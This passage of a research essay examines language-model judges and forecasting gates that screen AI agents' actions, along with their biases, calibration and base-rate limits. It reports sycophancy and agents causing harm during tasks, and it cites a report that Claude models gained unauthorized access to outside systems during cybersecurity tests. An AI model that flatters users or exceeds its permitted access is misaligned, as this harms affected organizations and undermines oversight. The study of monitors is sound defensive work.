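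These rates would be lower for ordinary cases. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting judgments when it argued from different moral theories. The average rate was about 30 percent on these scenarios and 17 percent on a random sample. A preference for inaction is also defensible in some cases when judging actions, since many people think that causing a harm is worse than allowing it. But whether the agent or the scheduled job deleted the logs shouldn't affect a judgment of whether the outcome is good.

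### Moods and unrelated text

Outcome descriptions may also contain material irrelevant to the outcome. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages before moral questions, on subjects such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They used 30 passages and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. They tested the passages on GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

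On questions with a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding unrelated, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 would choose the moral action by an average of 29.7 percentage points. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered it by no more than about 9 points for any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding unrelated text of any kind rather than from the text's unpleasantness.

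Mood mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behavior. Gemma 3 was 53 points more likely to call the behavior wrong with unpleasant passages than with neutral ones. Effects were consistently smallest for GPT-4.1, and images had weaker effects than text. Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments in which smells and noise affected whether people helped others, but they didn't test their passages on people, so the study can't show whether the models are more easily swayed than we are.

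*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) covers newer models and includes a small human comparison. Saim and Jiang added an emotion to descriptions of acts, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and asked seven models to rate each act's acceptability from 1 to 7. Across 4,678 acts on which people disagree, positive emotions raised Qwen 3 8B's average rating by 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the changes were 0.12 and 0.24.

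On a separate set of claims with agreed answers, adding emotions reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20 percent of groups for the small Llama model, and in 3 or 4 percent for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Four people rated 100 of the acts, and their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Their ratings didn't follow the pattern most models showed, but four people are too few to show how people in general respond.

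Remorse made the models rate an act as *more* acceptable. Of the emotional effects, this one looks sensible as a judgment of the person. But remorse doesn't change the outcome, since an administrator's regret won't restore the deleted records.

Grammatical errors seem to be less of a problem. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. They wrote versions of 17 good and bad actions with different numbers of grammatical errors, and other versions with cheap or expensive objects in the background. People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Grammar affected the models' *moral* ratings just as little, and these ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with people's in the models for which the paper gives detailed results.

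But moral content distorted some models' other ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water at 9.29. Morality didn't distort GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings, but the model's ratings of how much an object was worth correlated with the morality of the action nearby at 0.46, compared with 0.61 for the real price. A gate that adds a model's separate estimates of moral harm and financial cost could therefore count some of the moral harm twice, because the cost estimate might already include it.

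### Siding with the person who asks

Researchers call chatbots' habit of flattering users *sycophancy*. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who presented models with opposing sides of disputes from the same Reddit forum. The models supported both sides in nearly half the cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that a model's tendency to blame the narrator depends on the role the prompt gives it. Narrators who defended themselves got more blame when the prompt required a verdict, but models that were free to give advice rarely blamed the narrator. Across all the format changes, verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times, and the other way 395 times.

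A gate should therefore prompt the model to assess the outcome, not to reply to the owner who wants the disk fixed. A developer could test for sycophancy by describing the same deletion once in the owner's words and once in those of a customer who needs the old sign-in records. Both descriptions would have to contain the same facts, or a judge could reasonably give different verdicts.

### What reduces the effect

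One remedy is to rewrite every description in neutral language before the judge reads it. Shaw and colleagues suggest separating the collection of facts from the decision and cutting the prompt down to the core facts, but they didn't test this. The closest test is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, in which putting the posts in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts and made the explanations sound more confident. The posts had no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. Rewriting would help if it turned different descriptions of the same facts into nearly the same text. But the rewriter could drop the sentence about the audit trail, which would be worse than leaving the wording alone.

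A simpler approach is to use one fixed question format for every plan. Verdicts then can't differ because the format changed, so a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and expect them to hold for similar plans. The chosen format may still be a poor one, so the developer has to compare several formats against an agreed standard first. The developer also has to test again after any change to the prompt, even one that only moves the instructions.

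A judge can also answer several versions of the question. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of each question, with the options in both orders, and asked each version ten times, so each result averages 60 answers. If a model chooses the first option 10 percentage points too often, averaging over both orders cancels the error. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that is the same in every version, such as a tendency to answer "no" when they all ask whether the plan is acceptable. To offset that tendency, at least one version would have to ask whether the plan is unacceptable.

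In Lee and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters favored the same outcome in both versions of 84.4 percent of the scenarios, while Gemma 3 with 12 billion did so in 44.0 percent. A system that asked about both versions and sent every inconsistent case to a person would be practical with Llama but not with Gemma, at least for dilemmas this hard. It could still accept answers that were consistent but wrong.

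The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their 1,200-post sample through four models trained to reason at length, and 19.4 percent of verdicts still changed. Sauter and Schirmer saw only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on, and it didn't substantially help the one small model that Shaw and colleagues tested. When reasoning models rechecked their conclusions under every format, their verdicts agreed across formats 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when they never rechecked. The models probably rechecked the harder cases, so this difference doesn't show that rechecking lowers agreement.

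The order of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In Lee and colleagues' study, omission bias fell on average when the model reasoned step by step before answering, or first stated a moral principle and then applied it. It rose when the model had to imagine the reversed scenario, and when it gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because the later reasoning ended up defending the first answer. Even the helpful prompts made models choose action in both versions more often, so part of the improvement came from a bias toward action replacing omission bias.

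Telling a model to ignore irrelevant material didn't consistently help in Shaw and colleagues' tests, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. More specific prompts may do better. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on general decisions and found that such prompts reduced cognitive biases by up to 14.9 percent, while using larger models reduced them by up to 39.5 percent.

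These biases may come from how a model is trained. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the version with pretraining alone and one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that a developer could train a judge without introducing these biases, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

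Sauter and Schirmer found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by directly adjusting its internal activity. Lowering a judge's sensitivity might also make it stop responding to facts that should change the verdict. Testing only on reworded descriptions would not reveal this problem, since even a judge that refuses every plan gives consistent verdicts on them. A developer should therefore also test any remedy on pairs that differ in one important fact, as Haas and colleagues recommend.

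## Whether the predicted outcomes are good enough to judge

The experiments on accuracy and wording gave a model a finished description and treated it as true. At a gate, the description is a prediction, and if it is wrong, the model can judge it correctly and still let a harmful action through.

### Predicting what a command will do

Even a single database command can be hard to predict. In *MongoBench*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave four models small collections of records and asked which records a search would match. A delete command uses the same kind of search to select the records it removes. Each of the 300 searches combined three or four known traps in MongoDB, a widely used database program. For example, null marks an empty field, so a search for values "greater than null" looks as if it should match every record with something in that field, but it matches none.

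GPT-5.5 named exactly the right records for 92.1 percent of the searches, Claude Opus 4.8 for 85.1, a DeepSeek reasoning model for 72.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 70.1. GPT-5.5, Opus and Gemini wrote the searches, and they mispredicted 10 to 31 percent of their own. Error rates are probably lower on everyday searches, which contain fewer traps.

When the models were wrong, GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually listed too many records, which would cause false alarms at a gate, while Opus usually listed too few, which would cause missed harms.

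Running a search works better than predicting its result. With a tool that ran searches on the real database, Opus and GPT-5.5 got every answer right, and the DeepSeek model got 99.7 percent right. Gemini got 92.1 percent, mainly because it often altered the search before running it. So if a safe copy of the data exists, a gate should run the planner's exact command on the copy and give the judge the unedited result.

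Effects on other programs are harder to predict, because they can depend on unrecorded connections. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which programs a code change would break, using the results of changes they had run on simulated systems. They scored it by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted breakages that happen and recall R is the share of actual breakages that are predicted. Predicting breakages by following the recorded connections between programs gave an F1 of 0.431, and the trained model reached 0.571.

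It makes sense to use both methods, since the trained model did better on unrecorded connections and the simpler method did better on recorded ones. But on real software libraries, the F1 for breakages through unrecorded connections was only 0.198, even with information about how each program used the changed code. If the company's billing program reads the old logs and nobody has written this down, a predictor could easily miss it.

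### SafePred's forecasts

SafePred, the guardrail that Chen and colleagues released in February 2026, predicts the short-term and long-term effects of each action and scores the action's risk by the written policies it would break. A language model prepares these policies by extracting rules from safety documents and merging those that overlap. The system adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's task. After a refusal, the agent revises both the action and its overall plan.

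Chen and colleagues describe an agent that tried to get a project running by changing the version of Python that the whole computer used. The change looks like a harmless upgrade and would probably pass a check of the current screen. But it breaks other services that rely on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

In its own tests, SafePred made a GPT-4o agent follow the rules more often and complete more tasks. On 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that use a computer, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87 to 99 percent, and the share it completed rose from 22 to 35 percent. On 84 web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that doesn't forecast, reached about 93 percent compliance on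 both sets of tasks.

There is much less evidence that SafePred prevents *delayed* harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks, and the unguarded agent broke the rules in only three of them. SafePred prevented all three violations, but so did a general safety instruction in the agent's prompt. With that instruction, the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks, compared with ten when unguarded and apparently 11 with SafePred. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate as 35 percent both for these tasks and for all 100, but subtracting the successes on the other 56 from the overall total leaves only 11.

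A language model also judged whether the agent had followed the rules, so it may have missed some of the violations that SafePred missed. The results also depended on the predictor. With an 8-billion-parameter predictor trained on larger models' forecasts, compliance on OS-Harm reached 94 percent, but completion was only 23 percent.

### Guardrails that look only at the present

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails that don't predict outcomes. Each guardrail is given the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The labels from the best one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched human labels on 79.9 percent of 324 actions. On the 58 actions from tasks where the researchers had added a hazard, its labels matched on only half.

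In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that contains other history. Deleting everything would complete the task but destroy records that the user wants to keep. Across 45 such tasks, an unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent reached the user's goal every time but violated a safety condition in 17. With the guardrail, it violated a safety condition in 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it, so the number of safe completions stayed at 28.

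These results look much worse than SafePred's, but the comparison doesn't show that forecasting helps, because the agents and tasks differed. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also checked files, permissions and settings directly, which is a more demanding test than asking a language model whether the agent complied.

### The cost of checking

SafePred's written forecasts are slow and take a lot of computation. On OS-Harm, the guarded agent used about 248,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) per task, compared with 133,000 without a guardrail, and took about three times as long.

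*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written forecast with a small neural network. The network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of everything the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action would change it. It uses the predicted summary to estimate the risk that the action causes immediate harm or that the agent is heading towards harm later, then allows, pauses or blocks the action. A check took 25 milliseconds on average, compared with between 7 and 19 seconds for SafePred on the same benchmarks.

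To limit false alarms, the researchers ran the network on n safe runs and recorded the highest risk score in each. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold for pausing is the kth lowest of those scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 safe runs and a 5 percent target, k is 95, so at most four of the 99 runs would score above the threshold.

On new runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of safe ones. Those percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test probably contained very few runs. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74 to 77 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 9.8 to 29.4 percent of safe ones. A threshold that works for one kind of task may therefore cause many more false alarms on another.

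SafePred caught only 15 to 38 percent of the harmful runs in these tests. Lin and colleagues tested it on recorded runs rather than using it to guide an agent, so their results don't contradict the original ones. But a developer shouldn't expect either guardrail to perform as well on a company's servers as it did in the tests its designers chose.

DreamGuard also provides better evidence that forecasting itself helps. On one benchmark, Lin and colleagues removed the prediction step and scored the current state instead. DreamGuard still caught about the same share of harmful runs, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent. However, nobody can read DreamGuard's forecast, so a language model has no outcome description to judge, and a person reviewing a blocked action can't see which harm the network predicted.

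### Optional advice and enforced gates

Zhao and colleagues compared three setups. The agent had no forecasts, could request one as advice, or had to pass every eligible action through a gate. They tested four agents and usually used the same model as both agent and predictor.

One set of tasks came from HarnessAudit, the digital environment introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026). These tasks, such as filing a report, limit which tools and files the agent may use and what information it may share. The other set, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household chores. The table gives the results for the digital tasks, on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when the agent violates a limit, so it isn't the percentage of tasks that were safe.

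| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

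The gate raised every agent's safety score on the digital tasks, but it took 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agents without forecasts. On the household tasks, it took 3.2 times as many and helped much less. The share of chores completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4 to 33.0 percent for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. GLM's fell the most, from 28.3 to 21.2 percent.

Some of these differences may be chance. Zhao and colleagues reported three separate safety scores for Qwen on the digital tasks without forecasts, of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of confirmed safe completion was 27.5 percent without the option to ask for advice and 22.0 percent with it. It never asked, so forecasts can't have caused that drop. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points with the digital gate could easily be chance too.

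Optional advice seems more likely to have caused real harm for Qwen, because its safety score also fell when Gemini or a DeepSeek model made the forecasts. The harm may arise partly because agents treat a favorable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent that was ready to file a compliance report asked for a forecast, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

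More accurate forecasts might not solve this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), agents could test actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated robot environment before taking them. Most models did slightly worse on average with the copy than without it, although the GPT-5 models did not. Some agents rarely used the copy, and others misread the results.

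A gate stops an agent from ignoring a forecast, but the forecast can change when the agent proposes the same action again. In one household task, the gate blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and returned an instruction to switch the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The new forecast still described the strip as live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

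### Accuracy when harmful actions are rare

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that highly accurate predictors were often poor at detecting risky actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and a predictor flags 20 of the harmful actions and 10 of the harmless ones. It is right about 960 actions, so its accuracy is 96 percent, but it misses 30 of the 50 harmful actions. A predictor that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate, because 950 of the actions are harmless.

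The predictor flags only 40 percent of harmful actions here, a measure called recall. Zhao and colleagues also measured whether it named at least one rule the agent broke. The reason given matters when the planner revises its proposal. If the predictor flags the log deletion because it might slow the server, the planner may schedule it for midnight and still destroy the audit trail.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

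The same tests covered predictions up to six actions ahead on the digital tasks and three on the household ones. Several predictors detected far fewer risks beyond the next action, even when their accuracy stayed high. Predicting step by step wasn't consistently better or worse than predicting a later action directly. The test was hard because a predictor had to predict both the agent's next actions and their consequences, and the researchers compared its answer with the one continuation they had recorded.

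Other studies also found that forecasts get worse the further ahead they go, but how much worse depends on the setting. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found that language models predict a computer's next state well but do much worse over whole procedures. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that, in three text-based environments with fixed rules, consistency between a trained model's simulated runs and the real environment was 91 to 96 percent. Forecasts drifted more in open-ended settings.

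Outcomes are harder to predict when other people are also acting. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested models on Diplomacy, a strategy game in which several players move at once. Most models almost never predicted the full result correctly five steps ahead, and errors accumulated more when the models didn't know the other players' moves. An agent working on a company server faces the same difficulty, since somebody may start an audit or restore a backup in the meantime.

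*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner optimizing against a faulty world model may choose plans that succeed only in the forecast. A gate with a perfect judge could therefore still approve harmful plans if the planner searches for plans whose outcomes the predictor gets wrong. Turner made the same kind of objection about judges.

These results suggest making a new forecast after every step, using what has actually happened. The agent could move the logs to cheap storage, check which programs fail, and only then ask to delete the logs. The predictor also needs to learn about plans that the gate refuses, because otherwise nobody finds out whether the refusals were right. Su and colleagues restored a simulated system to the same state several times and tried a different change each time, including risky ones. A company could do this on a copy of its server.

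### Reversing the forecasts

If a gate makes an agent safer because its forecasts are informative, damaging the forecasts should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues damaged them in five ways. Four removed, garbled or replaced the explanation but kept the predictor's judgment about whether the action was risky. The fifth also reversed that judgment, so the gate blocked actions the predictor had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. In a separate test, the gate ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and used the observed result instead of a forecast.

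| Qwen's gate on the digital tasks | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original risk judgment with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecasts gave Qwen its highest safety score in the table. With reversed forecasts, GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7. The reversed gates allowed exactly the actions that the predictor labelled dangerous, but the agents rarely got far enough to do harm. On the server, a reversed gate might stop the agent from listing the log files, so it would never reach the command that deletes them.

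Blocking therefore accounts for some of the apparent safety, regardless of the forecast's content, but not necessarily all of it. The ordinary gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points and lowered completion by only 1.2, so it can't have worked mainly by stopping the agent. For GLM, safety rose by 10.1 points and completion fell by 8.4, so it is harder to tell how much the forecasts contributed.

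The irrelevant explanations are weaker evidence against forecasting, since the gate could still use the original risk judgment. They suggest that a good explanation helps an agent find an acceptable way to finish the task, because Qwen's completion rate fell by 10.5 points without one.

Replacing ordinary forecasts with true results from the copy raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 without reducing completion, but it didn't improve safety for Qwen or GLM. Each test covers a single action, so an agent can pass one check and cause harm several actions later. A gate may need to evaluate the whole plan even when it has an exact description of what the next command will do.

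### Controls for a claim of greater safety

Anyone claiming that a judge made an agent safer should report how much work the agent completed, preferably as the share of tasks it finished safely. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score. Yet 60 percent of the main agent-safety benchmarks reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) measure safety alone.

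A higher completion rate doesn't prove that the verdicts caused the improvement. If a gate blocks 15 percent of actions, researchers should compare it with a gate that blocks 15 percent at random and gives the agent the same number of retries. The difference in completion rates would show what the verdicts add. Zhao and colleagues didn't include this comparison, and reversing the forecasts is a poor substitute because it can block far more actions than the ordinary gate.

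*Outcome Monitors* (2026) used a similar control for warnings about tools that fail without reporting an error. Two models attempted 57 tasks each. Without warnings, they completed 12 and 14. With warnings triggered by signs of failure, they completed 16 and 17. When the same warnings appeared at unrelated moments, the models completed 17 and 15. The differences between the two warning conditions are too small to show that well-timed warnings worked better.

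Tests of the judge alone also need a control, such as a judge that always gives the same verdict. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that five of 21 models scored lower than this. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, the constant answer has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). A score of 0.690 therefore means that about 53 percent of the cases were unsafe. Harmful plans are probably much rarer in normal work, which changes how useful a warning is, as the next section explains.

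The gate also gives the planner extra chances to think. To separate this benefit from that of the forecasts, researchers could have an ungated agent reconsider its actions until it has used as many tokens as the gated one. They should repeat every setup several times, since Qwen's baseline alone varied by two points. They should also check the final files and records directly wherever possible.

### Checking rules and judging outcomes

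Even with these controls, most of the results would address a narrower question than whether an outcome is desirable. SafePred and the gates that Zhao and colleagues tested check whether an action breaks a stated rule. If a rule requires the company to keep sign-in records for two years, the predictor has to identify which files contain those records and how old they are. Without such a rule, it has to infer that somebody might need the records and judge whether that matters more than a full disk. Bengio's harm predictor would also need people to define the harm.

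A list of rules can easily leave out important harms. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reorganizes a database exactly as the user asked but removes a constraint (a built-in check on the data) that other programs rely on. SafePred's general rule about serving the user's task might not catch this, because the change does serve the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that vague or incomplete policies limit SafePred even when its forecasts are accurate.

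To test the effect of less specific rules, Zhao and colleagues gave predictors in the household environment the rules for the particular task, rules extracted from other examples, or general safety guidance. With the extracted rules or general guidance, predictors often missed risks even though their overall accuracy stayed high.

OSGuard comes closer to testing open-ended judgment. Its human labelers marked an action as unsafe if it would cause a serious side effect beyond what the task required, even if no rule prohibited that effect. Gemini 3 Pro Preview caught about 70 percent of the unsafe actions, a figure calculated from its precision and F1.

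## Confidence, rare harms and the tests a judge would have to pass

A judge that misses 30 percent of unsafe actions, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in OSGuard, would be more useful if its confidence showed which verdicts to doubt. The gate could then act on the confident verdicts and send the others to a person. This works only if the judge is well calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 verdicts against an agreed standard and groups them by the judge's stated confidence.

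| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 99% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 9 points |

A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|.

Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in group k, N is the total, aₖ is the share that are right and cₖ is the stated confidence. For this judge, the ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points.

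This average doesn't show that the largest gap is in the 99 percent group, whose verdicts a gate would probably act on without human review. A low ECE also doesn't make a judge useful. This judge is right 82.5 percent of the time, so if it reported 82.5 percent confidence in every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the gate choose which verdicts to send to a person.

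### Predicting how many people would object

In the table, every verdict is either right or wrong. When reasonable people disagree about an outcome, the judge can instead predict what share of them would object to it. If 70 percent of administrators would object to deleting the server's old logs, the best prediction is 0.7.

To score such a prediction q, the developer can ask one administrator at random and set y to 1 if they object and 0 if they don't. The *Brier score* is (q − y)², and lower is better. If a share s of administrators would object, the average score is

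s(1 − s) + (q − s)².

With s = 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, 0.5 scores 0.25, and 1 scores 0.30, where lower is better. The judge therefore does best by predicting the actual share, and exaggerating worsens its score. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.21 because the administrators disagree, so developers should compare judges on the same plans.

A prediction of 0.7 that a person would object to deleting some logs can mean two things. The judge may not know whether the logs have a backup and expect everyone to object if they don't, in which case checking for a backup would settle the question. Or everyone may know the facts, and 30 percent still think the deletion is fine. Then more facts won't help, and somebody has to decide whose opinion counts. Asking ten people about each plan instead of one can distinguish these cases, because in the first case all ten should give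 the same answer.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the judge for one. A developer can also read the probability that the model assigned to the word "acceptable" as it wrote its verdict, or run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same answer.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calculates confidence in three ways for 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two answers. It finds that the main problem is overconfidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also finds that judges are systematically overconfident, and proposes a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. Judges might be more or less overconfident when deciding whether an outcome is acceptable than when picking the better answer.

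The evidence on repeated runs is better for moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording mostly changes verdicts that already vary when a model is given the same prompt again. Repeated runs can therefore help a gate find fragile verdicts, but they miss many. Models usually repeated their verdicts when nothing changed, yet they gave the same verdict under all three prompt formats in only 35.7 percent of cases. One format didn't ask for a verdict, which probably lowered the figure.

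A judge can also repeat the same mistake every time. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that examines students on their programs. When the researchers ran the grading of 50 examinations five times, the scores agreed almost perfectly (0.978, where 1 is perfect). They point out that a second examination would have different questions and answers, so this figure doesn't show how reliable one examination is. In six cases, the scores still varied by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point change on one answer moved the average into a different band of the score table. Similarly, if a gate refuses plans with a risk above 1 percent, estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 percent on two runs lead to opposite decisions.

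Developers can correct overconfidence by replacing the judge's stated confidence with its observed accuracy. For the judge in the table, this means using 90 percent wherever its stated confidence is 99 percent. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) investigates whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, and notes that several earlier studies of judges' confidence hadn't tested this.

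A judge that is well calibrated in the test may not be in use, and one reason is that harmful plans are rarer in use. Suppose half the test plans are harmful, and the judge is right that 90 percent of the plans in some group are harmful. Harmful plans are then nine times as likely as acceptable ones to be in that group. If only one real plan in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that a real plan in the group is harmful are 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9 percent. A judge with perfect calibration in the test would therefore overstate the risk of these plans a hundredfold in use.

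### One harmful plan in a thousand

When harmful plans are rare, a rejection is also weaker evidence that a plan is harmful. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 plans are harmful, and a judge catches 95 percent of the harmful plans and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the acceptable ones. It would reject 95 harmful plans and 1,998 acceptable ones.

| | Judge rejects | Judge approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
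| Harmful plans | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable plans | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 rejections are right, or about 4.5 percent.

The judge may still be useful, since 5 harmful plans get through instead of 100. Catching the other 95 justifies 1,998 false alarms only if a missed harm is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true of losing the only copy of an audit trail, but not of deleting a file that the company can restore in a minute.

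A person could review the rejected plans in about 105 hours at three minutes each, compared with 5,000 hours for all 100,000 plans. But the reviewer would approve about 95 percent of the rejected plans, and might start approving them without reading them. The company should therefore measure the reviewer's miss rate too.

Real harms can be much rarer than one in 1,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no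 others as severe.

Even a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 9,200 false alarms across the roughly 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which contained one incident per 2.3 million. An earlier search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from models with internet access, and a judge would likewise miss any plan it wasn't shown, however accurate it was.

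### How many harmful plans a test needs

A judge that catches every harmful plan in a test may still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent harmful plans is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 percent and 300 plans, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A perfect result on 300 harmful plans therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1 percent.

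| Harmful plans tested, with no misses | Miss rate that the test can rule out |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 53% |
| 17 | above 16% |
| 56 | above 5.2% |
| 300 | above 1.0% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

With no misses, the limit is about 3/n unless n is very small. A single miss among the 300 plans would raise the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent.

The first row applies to Anthropic's search, which found all four known incidents. A search that misses half of all such incidents could still have found those four, and the known ones may have been easier to find than the rest.

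The next two rows roughly match the smallest and largest sets of harmful content in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), which tested 37 general-purpose models as judges of chatbot answers. It used eight datasets with 534 entries in total. One person labeled every entry, and about half the entries in each set were positive. The paper concludes that model judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. But the set on successful jailbreaks had only 34 entries, about 17 of them positive, and a judge that caught all of those could still have a true miss rate of 16 percent.

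Judges also look better on balanced test sets than they would when screening real plans, where harm is rare. The judge in the 100,000-plan example would have an F1 of 0.96 if half the plans were harmful, but 0.09 if one in 1,000 were. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, so developers should report those two rates separately and use them to calculate how the judge would perform on the real mix of plans.

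Collecting 300 harmful plans is hard when they are rare. A company would have to search 300,000 ordinary plans, on average, to find that many, and somebody would have to recognize them. Developers will therefore usually have to write harmful plans themselves or use a planner to search for them. The plans also need to vary, because 300 versions of the same log deletion mostly test one thing. A judge that handles log deletion well could still approve a disastrous change to a database.

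### Agreement with experts

A miss rate also depends on who decided which plans were harmful. If two experts often disagree, a judge can't consistently agree with both. Developers should measure how often experts agree with one another before deciding how often the judge should agree with them.

Raw agreement is misleading when most plans are acceptable. Two reviewers who each approve 95 percent of plans at random will agree 90.5 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

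κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The random reviewers have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

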